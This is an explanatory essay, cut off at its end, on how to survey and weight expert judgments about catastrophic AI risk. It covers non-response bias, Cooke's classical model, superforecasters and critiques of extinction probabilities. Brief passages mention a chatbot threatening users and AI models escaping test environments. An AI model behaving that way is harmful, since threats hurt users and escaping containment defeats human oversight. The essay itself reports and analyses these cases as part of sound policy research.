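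Comparisons between surveys need the same care. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but the paper's definition of catastrophe included any loss of more than $100 billion.

### How non-response can distort a result

Careful wording does nothing about the people who never reply. Suppose that 20,000 researchers receive a survey and 3,000 answer, roughly as in 2023. Of those 3,000, 1,200 give at least a 10% chance to catastrophe, so the reported share is 40%. Now suppose that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, with response rates of 33% and 11%:

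- The 1,200 worried respondents represent 1,200 ÷ 0.33, or about 3,640 worried researchers.
- The other 1,800 respondents represent 1,800 ÷ 0.11, or about 16,360 researchers who are less worried.
- The true share of worried researchers is 3,640 ÷ 20,000, or about 18%.

In general, if *s* is the share of respondents who are worried and *k* is how many times as likely worried people are to reply, then

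true share = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

With *s* at 40%, the result depends heavily on *k*:

| Worried people's likelihood of replying, relative to others | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |
| Five times as likely | 12% |

The 3,000 answers don't show which row is correct. If an analyst assumes nothing about the 17,000 people who didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them is worried, to 91%, if all of them are. Inviting three times as many people would leave that range just as wide at the same response rate. Raising the response rate to 60% would narrow it to between 24% and 64%, which is why AI Impacts pays respondents.

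The median is vulnerable in the same way. If half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and such people were three times as likely to reply as other researchers, the true median would be lower than the published one. Only a quarter of all researchers would give 5% or more, though that would still be a great many people.

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed more replies than AI Impacts but face the same problem, because a smaller share of the people they invited took part. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people with recent AI papers in an online repository, paid nobody and sent two reminders in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

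### Attempts to measure the bias

Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, tried to find out what non-respondents thought. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups, 549 people in all, and received 170 responses. Among other things, they asked how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome would be if machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The groups that replied most readily were also the most pessimistic:

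| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted events that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was asking. The general-intelligence group was a fifth of the people invited but supplied more than two-fifths of the responses, which raised the overall mean to 18%. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the mean to about 12%. This corrects for the imbalance between groups, but not for differences within each group between people who replied and people who did not.

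One refusal suggests that such differences exist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to take part. Three agreed. Two were most-cited authors, and both expected human-level machines sooner than their group had. The third person's dates were mixed. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected slower progress, but they conceded that three people were too few for a confident judgment. Those three may also differ from the 25 who still refused, and the published comparison covers only when people expected human-level machines, not how dangerous they thought the machines would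 be.

AI Impacts had data to check whether sceptics abandoned its survey when they saw the extinction questions. Grace found that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Another 15% or so of those who looked at the questions left before answering any, which would be roughly 500 people in 2023. Even if all of them were unworried, including them would lower a 40% share of worried respondents only to about 34%.

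So most of the people missing from the survey never looked at the questions. Their views on risk could have kept them away only if they guessed the topic, perhaps because they recognised the organisers. Grace tried different names and logos on the 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though this was not a careful experiment. The results could still be biased if researchers who expect AI to become very powerful are keener to answer questions about "the future of AI progress". O'Donovan and colleagues found existential worries in 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable, against 1% of those who do not.

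The demographic checks found modest differences in response rates. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have made the results slightly too optimistic. None of these gaps approaches the threefold difference in the worked example. But the most relevant gap, between researchers with different opinions of AI risk, is the hardest to measure, because nobody can look up a non-respondent's opinion the way they can a university degree.

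Grace's most persuasive check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, "a great deal", so AI safety specialists probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample. Grace then looked at people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", and who were therefore unlikely to have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

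This makes it unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the headline figure. It is weaker evidence against the opposite bias, in which firm sceptics such as Dreyfus decline to take part, because such sceptics have often thought about the subject a great deal. But if people who can barely remember considering the question give the same median as everyone else, their 5% may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" rather than the result of analysis.

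Self-selection is much stronger at a public event. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers 89 of them gave before and after the talk. The median probability they gave for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% before Soares spoke and 70% afterwards, compared with 5% for the AI Impacts researchers. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the Harvard attendees were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

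Another question allows a cleaner comparison because it repeated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The surveys took place up to three years apart and most of the audience were not students, but much of the gap between 40% and 93% probably comes from who chose to attend. The timing of a survey can also affect the answers, and some participants in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* answered it after reading their meeting's agenda and memos.

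### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Some critics object to the AI Impacts questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that asking in this way promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

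O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think asking for predictions conceals the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They would prefer policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about later ones.

Grace replies that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. As for privileged knowledge, Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and should serve only as rough estimates. But governments already act on guesses about the future when they speed up or regulate a technology, and Grace would rather have the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. The answers also refute the claim that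 nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

None of the criticisms undermines that last, modest use of the survey. A biased sample or a suggestive question could inflate the 5%, but if almost nobody in the field gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, neither flaw could easily produce more than a thousand published researchers who did. The survey gives much weaker support to claims that depend on the exact figure, such as that the risk is 5% rather than 1%.

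Grace also criticises the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its lower response rate, for reporting no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for removing about 20% of completed surveys. The March 2026 paper explains that the removed surveys came from people who had not ticked a consent box. The other two criticisms stand, and they matter because people who find talk of extinction silly might be especially keen, or especially reluctant, to answer a university's questions about AI and society.

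Both teams would benefit from Grace's suggestion of paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If organisers chose those people at random and their response rate rose from 15% to, say, 50%, the extra replies would come from people who normally ignore surveys. Non-response bias would look small if the share of worried researchers stayed near 40%, while a fall to 25% would show how much the cheaper survey had overstated worry.

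Neither team set out to survey insiders. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts found median risks of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but it drew its respondents from a list of authors, so it missed company staff who do not publish, including many who might know most about unreleased systems. Only the companies have complete staff lists, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make researchers' views harder to obtain as more of the field moves into industry.

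Even if every insider responded, an official would have a wide spread of probabilities and no reason to prefer one person's 1% to another's 50%. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and did not test whether any of them forecast well. Someone who has studied the danger for a decade and someone who first thought about it on opening the survey each contribute one answer.

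## The case for weighting experts by tested performance

Advocates of performance weighting would test experts on questions with known answers before trusting their judgments, just as a laboratory checks a new thermometer against known temperatures. The mathematician Roger Cooke, who devised the best-known method for this, argues that expert judgments should face the same quality controls as any other scientific data, according to Research Outreach.

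Most experts who take such tests do badly. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, show the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006. About 73% scored below 0.05, which means that a well-calibrated expert would make errors as large as theirs by chance less than one time in twenty. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity, were statistically accurate.

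Reputation is a poor guide to which experts will pass the test. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which colleagues' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not test performance. Weighting experts by citations can also give badly calibrated results. An official who trusts a company's chief scientist over a junior engineer is relying on similar signals.

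### The classical model, step by step

Cooke and two colleagues proposed their method in 1988. It became known as the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. It treats an expert's statement of uncertainty as a hypothesis and tests how well it fits the data.

Experts answer two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones policymakers need answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who gives 10, 25 and 60 for the number of serious AI incidents next year thinks there is a 5% chance of 10 or fewer, a 50% chance of more than 25, and a 5% chance of more than 60.

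The three percentiles create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst counts the share of answers that actually fell in each range and calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ), summed over the four ranges

where N is the number of calibration questions, sᵢ is the share of answers in a range, pᵢ is the share that should be there, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty range adds nothing. D is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge.

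The statistical accuracy score is the probability that chance alone would produce a D at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. Analysts calculate it using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Colson and Cooke give a simpler example, in which a well-calibrated expert who states ten 90% ranges would miss three or more answers only 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

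An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For a quantity on a fixed scale, the formula is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), summed over the four ranges

where rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that a range covers. The analyst averages this over all the calibration questions. Suppose the question is what score, from 0 to 100, a new AI model will get on a test. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 earns 0.55 for information. One who gives 40, 50 and 60 earns 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. If the scale has no natural limits, the analyst usually takes the span of everyone's answers, including the true one if known, and extends it by 10% at each end.

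The expert's weight is then

weight = statistical accuracy × information

unless statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 100% and takes the weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions. The classical model therefore keeps the mean as its pooling rule and changes only how much each person contributes to it.

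The cut-off keeps the score proper, meaning that over many questions experts do best by stating what they believe. Theory doesn't set its level, so the analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each pooled result on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of accuracy and information. This often removes people with good scores. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, argues that the analyst has not "rejected" them, because a smaller group already captures what they had to contribute.

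### A worked example

Two experts answer ten calibration questions. The table shows how many of the true answers fell in each of their ranges.

| | Up to the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Half of the answers fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges, when only one in ten should have. The values of D are:

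- Expert A: 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89
- Expert B: 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4) = 10.6

Suppose that Expert B's ranges were also narrower, and earned twice as much for information.

| | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 97% |
| Expert B | 0.014 | 1.10 | 0.015 | 3% |

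Expert B would need to be about 59 times as informative as Expert A to get equal weight. Colson and Cooke note that information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving precise answers. With a cut-off of 0.05, Expert B would get no weight.

Now suppose the target question is how much damage AI-enabled attacks will do in a given year. Expert A's answers imply a 5% chance that the damage will exceed some disastrous level, and Expert B's imply 40%. Equal weighting gives 22.5%, performance weighting gives 6.1%, and performance weighting with the cut-off gives 5%. Expert B's more worried forecast gets little or no weight under the last two methods because B scored worse on the ten calibration questions. Expert A's forecast would have been discounted just as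 heavily if the scores had been reversed.

With only ten questions, small differences in score mean little. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in each outer range. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges. One scored 0.83. The other's middle estimates were exactly right on four questions, but this expert scored 0.39 because the scoring counts an exact hit as falling in the lower range. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good, but the weighting formula would still give the first expert more than twice the weight of the second if their information scores were similar.

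A seriously overconfident expert can also outscore a well-calibrated one by luck. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compared a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the answers. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% with ten. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15.

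The weighting can be drastic. In a study of the American Great Lakes, the classical model gave all the weight to two of nine specialists. The nine estimated what invasive species carried by ships were costing fisheries and other users of the lakes. They also answered 13 calibration questions, such as the size of the 2006 commercial catch, whose answers government agencies published only after the interviews. According to Colson and Cooke, the specialists' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

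Equal weighting gave similar pooled central estimates, but its 90% ranges were 34% wider on average. It scored 0.044 for accuracy, compared with 0.928 for performance weighting. That comparison is biased towards performance weighting because the analysts used the same 13 questions to set the weights. However, performance weighting also did better in most studies when Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested it on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

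### Picking a few people by track record

Cooke's method adjusts the weights within a panel of about ten specialists, whereas the Good Judgment Project started with thousands of volunteers and kept the best forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the groups could use any strategy, and the most accurate by Brier score would win.

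The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. Its volunteers were 40 on average and 57% had postgraduate training, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Each year the organisers put the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, in teams with each other (in a pool of 3,000, that would be 60 people). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the win to this selection, along with training, teamwork and better algorithms for combining the forecasts.

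If all 3,000 forecasters had guessed at random, 60 would have finished in the top 2%, but their scores would have dropped back to average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, so their first-year results were not mainly luck. Their later scores don't measure individual talent alone, though. Members of the elite teams were more likely than other volunteers to share news and question their teammates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

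Cooke regards dropping weaker forecasters as a form of performance weighting. But in an interview, *Building on Foundations* (2021), he says this approach takes too much time and too many people to use for problems in science and engineering. Thousands of people can follow the news about the South China Sea, but far fewer understand how an AI model might help someone grow a virus.

The two methods also reward different skills. Cooke imagines two people who forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, each giving 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is timid, because it rains on every day this person puts above 50% and on no other day. The timid forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, despite giving a 45% chance of rain on 100 days that all stayed dry.

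Someone who carries an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not should listen to the timid forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. A regulator that acts on any risk above 5% should prefer the calibrated forecaster, because it needs small probabilities to match how often the events happen. This is a good reason to check calibration separately for decisions about unlikely disasters, rather than rely on the Brier score alone.

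### What a tested panel on AI risk would need

Some of the infrastructure for testing experts already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers look forward to identifying the most accurate panellists on near-term questions and seeing what those people believe about other topics.

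A panel using the classical model would be smaller, with perhaps a dozen members, including insiders from several companies, outside evaluators, and specialists in biology or computer security. Its target questions would have to be about quantities, such as how many people AI-assisted attacks will injure in 2028. Hanea and Nane say that analysts have rarely used Cooke's version of the model for yes-or-no events, and that this version needs many more calibration questions. The panel therefore could not simply add "Will AI cause human extinction?" to its list.

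Calibration questions should resemble the target questions as closely as possible. Hanea and Nane most favour predictions about the same subject, and would use past facts from a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. General knowledge won't do, because experts are no better at it than other people and their scores don't predict how well they will answer questions in their own field. Four questions that might suit AI insiders are:

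| Calibration question | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What length of software task will the best public model complete 80% of the time by the end of the year? | Results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems | METR may change its set of tasks |
| What share of an outside evaluator's hacking tasks will a named model solve? | The evaluator's report, due after the session | The developer's staff may already know |
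| How many incidents will the MIT AI Incident Tracker list for the next quarter? | The public tracker | The count depends on what people report |
| How many times as often will novices complete a laboratory task with an AI model as without one? | A trial still in progress | Such trials are slow and expensive |

The laboratory question is closest to the catastrophic risks that worry governments, but organisers would have few like it. Questions about test results are more plentiful and can quickly separate good forecasters from bad ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered a version of the METR question in April and May. The figure then stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview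 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some AI tests make poor forecasting questions. In late 2025 the institute's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and one lucky solution would have moved the score by almost seven points.

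Ten test scores may also provide much less evidence than ten independent questions would. The accuracy score assumes that the answers fall into an expert's ranges independently of one another, but Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to improve together. One unexpectedly strong model could push every result above an expert's 95th percentile, and the formula would count that one surprise as ten mistakes. Mixing test scores with incident counts, trial results and figures for computing power would reduce the problem. The forecasts examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did vary somewhat in accuracy. The median forecast was 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the actual result was 40.7%, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

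Critics doubt that any calibration questions can represent the ones policymakers care about. Cooke's standard reply is to ask whether anyone would weight two experts equally on the target questions if one had been accurate and informative on the calibration questions and the other wildly overconfident. Few people would, but preferring the accurate expert does not justify weighting the two 97 to 3. Whether such an extreme ratio is justified depends on how far skill carries over from one kind of question to another, which remains unknown for long-run catastrophic risk.

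### Cost, reluctance and leaks

Testing experts adds to an already heavy workload. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one model of a ransomware attack. Fifteen calibration questions would increase the number of estimates by 30%. Cooke thinks an individual interview must not exceed four hours, and calls even that "gruelling". The analyst also needs people from the field to help find suitable questions, and those people then cannot join the panel. Cooke considers finding enough qualified analysts the greatest challenge for such studies.

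Advocates reply that any proper elicitation would incur most of the expense. Organisers of AI studies already recruit experts, brief them and collect ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts make private estimates, see the group's median, discuss their disagreements and then revise their estimates. Calibration questions would fit into the private round. Colson and Cooke accept that measuring uncertainty may not be worthwhile when it would barely affect what anyone does, so organisers could save the full procedure for decisions that depend on the answer.

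A cheaper option is to use language models to simulate the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates such panels and describes performance weighting and similar protocols as standard in high-stakes fields. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted to explore the idea because human experts are scarce. The difficulty is that AI systems would be estimating the dangers of AI systems. Calibration questions would at least show whether the simulated experts' ranges were reliable on checkable questions.

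Experts may also dislike being scored because poor results could damage a senior researcher's reputation or displease their employer. Organisers can publish the answers and scores under code numbers, which lets outsiders repeat the calculation without identifying the experts. Organisers can also explain that the test measures how well someone expresses uncertainty, which is only part of expertise. Cooke asks experts to accept the method in advance, but they don't have to adopt the pooled result as their own opinion.

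AI company employees have already given forecasts to researchers, for example in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, though it is easier to agree to make a forecast than to let it determine your influence. Those who accept a test may also differ from those who refuse, so scoring a panel can introduce its own selection effect.

Some participants might try to manipulate the result. Cooke says this is possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that in all his applications he suspected only one expert of letting business interests shape the answers. AI insiders are a harder case because the scoring rule rewards honesty only on questions that someone will eventually check. A participant could answer the calibration questions carefully, earn a high weight and then bias the answers about catastrophe. Hanea and Nane note that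 experts may not recognise calibration questions about the future if organisers mix them in with the target questions. But experts could probably still tell a question about mass casualties from a routine one about test scores.

Leaks are a more specific worry for companies. An employee who gives a range of 71 to 73 for an unreleased model's test score has effectively disclosed the score, even without naming a source. Such a question would also be useless for measuring calibration, because the employee is remembering the answer rather than estimating it.

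Organisers can avoid both problems by asking questions whose answers no panellist's employer holds. Hanea and Nane suggest using official reports that are not yet public. For AI, these could come from a government testing institute or an independent laboratory, and the organisers would keep the results sealed until everyone had answered. But the test would then leave out what happens inside the insiders' own companies, which is the subject they know best.

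## The case for reasoned assessment without a single pooled number

A panel that weights its members by test scores still produces one combined estimate. Some critics think a government should not base decisions about catastrophic AI risk on such an estimate, whatever the weights. They want officials to read the experts' reasons, check them against the evidence and see how far the experts disagree. An insider who gives a 20% chance of disaster may be relying on a failed safety test, a theory about machine goals or general unease, and officials can't tell which from the number alone.

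### The argument against probabilities of extinction

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on extinction forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using forecasts privately. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open-weight models, for example, would hurt everyone who stood to benefit from them. A government that justified the ban with a 10% chance of extinction would owe those people an explanation of the 10%, which only the forecaster could give.

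Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for human extinction from AI. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

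Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and governance, which no comparable theory describes. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Even if they were right, their estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

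That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

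Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting other events would carry over to AI risk, so they don't think a good track record can make up for a missing explanation. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. It is also hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better Brier score.

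The figure of a trillion questions applies when the two forecasters answer different questions, because luck in which questions each one gets can then outweigh a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Organisers could ask about that many unlikely near-term events, such as whether each of many named companies will suffer a serious data breach next month. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the thought experiment suggests, though it is still uncertain whether skill carries over.

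Narayanan and Kapoor also see no reason to expect pooling to help, since most forecasters may share a bias that averaging would preserve. Their argument is strongest for forecasts of human extinction. It is weaker for forecasts of next year's damage from AI-enabled fraud, where there are past losses to draw on, and it doesn't apply to an insider's report of what happened in a test.

### Deciding without a stated number

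Grace's reply to critics of surveys applies here too: officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the rule, the rule prevents more expected damage than it costs when

0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion > $1 billion, or *p* > 0.02%

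An official who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is implicitly treating the chance as 0.02% or less. Stating that number would at least let other people challenge it. Inaction must also be legitimate, because a government that does nothing about a danger exposes people to a risk that some of them reasonably reject.

This reply shows that officials often don't need a precise estimate of *p*, though not that anyone can estimate it well. The tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, are both far above 0.02%, so an official could support this rule without deciding which group was right. The most sceptical participants, who put the risk close to zero, might still reject it. A rule that cost $1 trillion would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 20%, and almost none of the range of opinion would support it.

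Another reply is that governments will systematically neglect some dangers if they wait for very strong evidence, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and each success made engineers more comfortable ignoring warnings. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the chatbot's behaviour. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

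Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on some uses of a model. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind, which includes requirements to register large models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They think the main downside is some unnecessary paperwork.

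That is a good answer for registration and incident reports, which officials can justify without agreeing on any probability of extinction. It is less convincing for expensive requirements such as repeated outside audits, and it doesn't help officials decide whether to stop a model's release. Casper and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among those calling for evidence first, but the two positions are compatible on inexpensive measures. A government could ignore every forecast of extinction and still require companies to report when their models escape a test environment.

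### When to keep experts' answers apart

Granger Morgan, who has elicited judgments from climate and health scientists for decades, often does not combine them. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan cautions against averaging experts who hold different views of how the world works. If one expert thinks a pollutant is harmless below a certain dose and another thinks every dose does damage, the average of their estimates may reflect neither expert's view. Analysts can instead run the policy calculation separately with each expert's figures and see whether the decision changes.

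Suppose, again, that four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. A cheap safeguard that is worthwhile above 0.02% is justified by all four estimates, so pooling adds nothing. A costly one that is worthwhile only above 5% is justified by just two of them. The official then knows that the decision depends on why one expert says 1% and another says 10%, and can ask them. A pooled figure of 15.3% or 3.2% would have settled the decision without revealing the disagreement.

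Separate answers can still hide how much each person knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has one. But three faces are hidden, so anywhere from one to four of the six could have stars. Lohn calls the minimum, 1/6, the "Belief" in a star and the maximum, 4/6, its "Plausibility". The gap between them represents ignorance.

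Lohn suggests asking experts on AI risk for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. Two experts who both say 25% may give very different answers:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a firm view | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
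| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% |

New evidence should move the second expert much more than the first, so research is more useful to an official who has heard mainly from people like the second. Officials can use this idea without the mathematics. Lohn recommends that anyone asking for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers are still personal judgments, so a sceptic who rejects an unexplained 25% has no reason to accept an unexplained 0.996.

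### Delphi and IDEA

Experts can explain their views to one another before presenting them to officials. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts do this without the pressure they may feel in a meeting to defer to the most senior or confident person. Participants answer anonymously and give reasons. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and participants can revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds.

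Letting experts revise their answers after discussion can remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding, such as when two experts use "catastrophe" in different senses. But participants may also conform, moving towards the group's median without having learned anything. The organiser therefore needs to record why people changed their answers and by how much. Discussion may or may not make the estimates more accurate.

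The IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, adds a conversation to the Delphi method. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then discusses the differences, a facilitator probes the reasons, and everyone gives a second answer. For each quantity an expert supplies four figures:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
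- a best guess
- the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Asking for the extremes before the best guess discourages people from settling on one number and adding a narrow margin around it. The group doesn't have to agree, and the analyst usually combines the second answers with equal weights. IDEA produces both a pooled number and a record of the reasons, which an official can still use if they distrust the number.

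### Cyber-risk models built on IDEA

Researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals and states carry out cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they split the risk into parts that experts can judge separately:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

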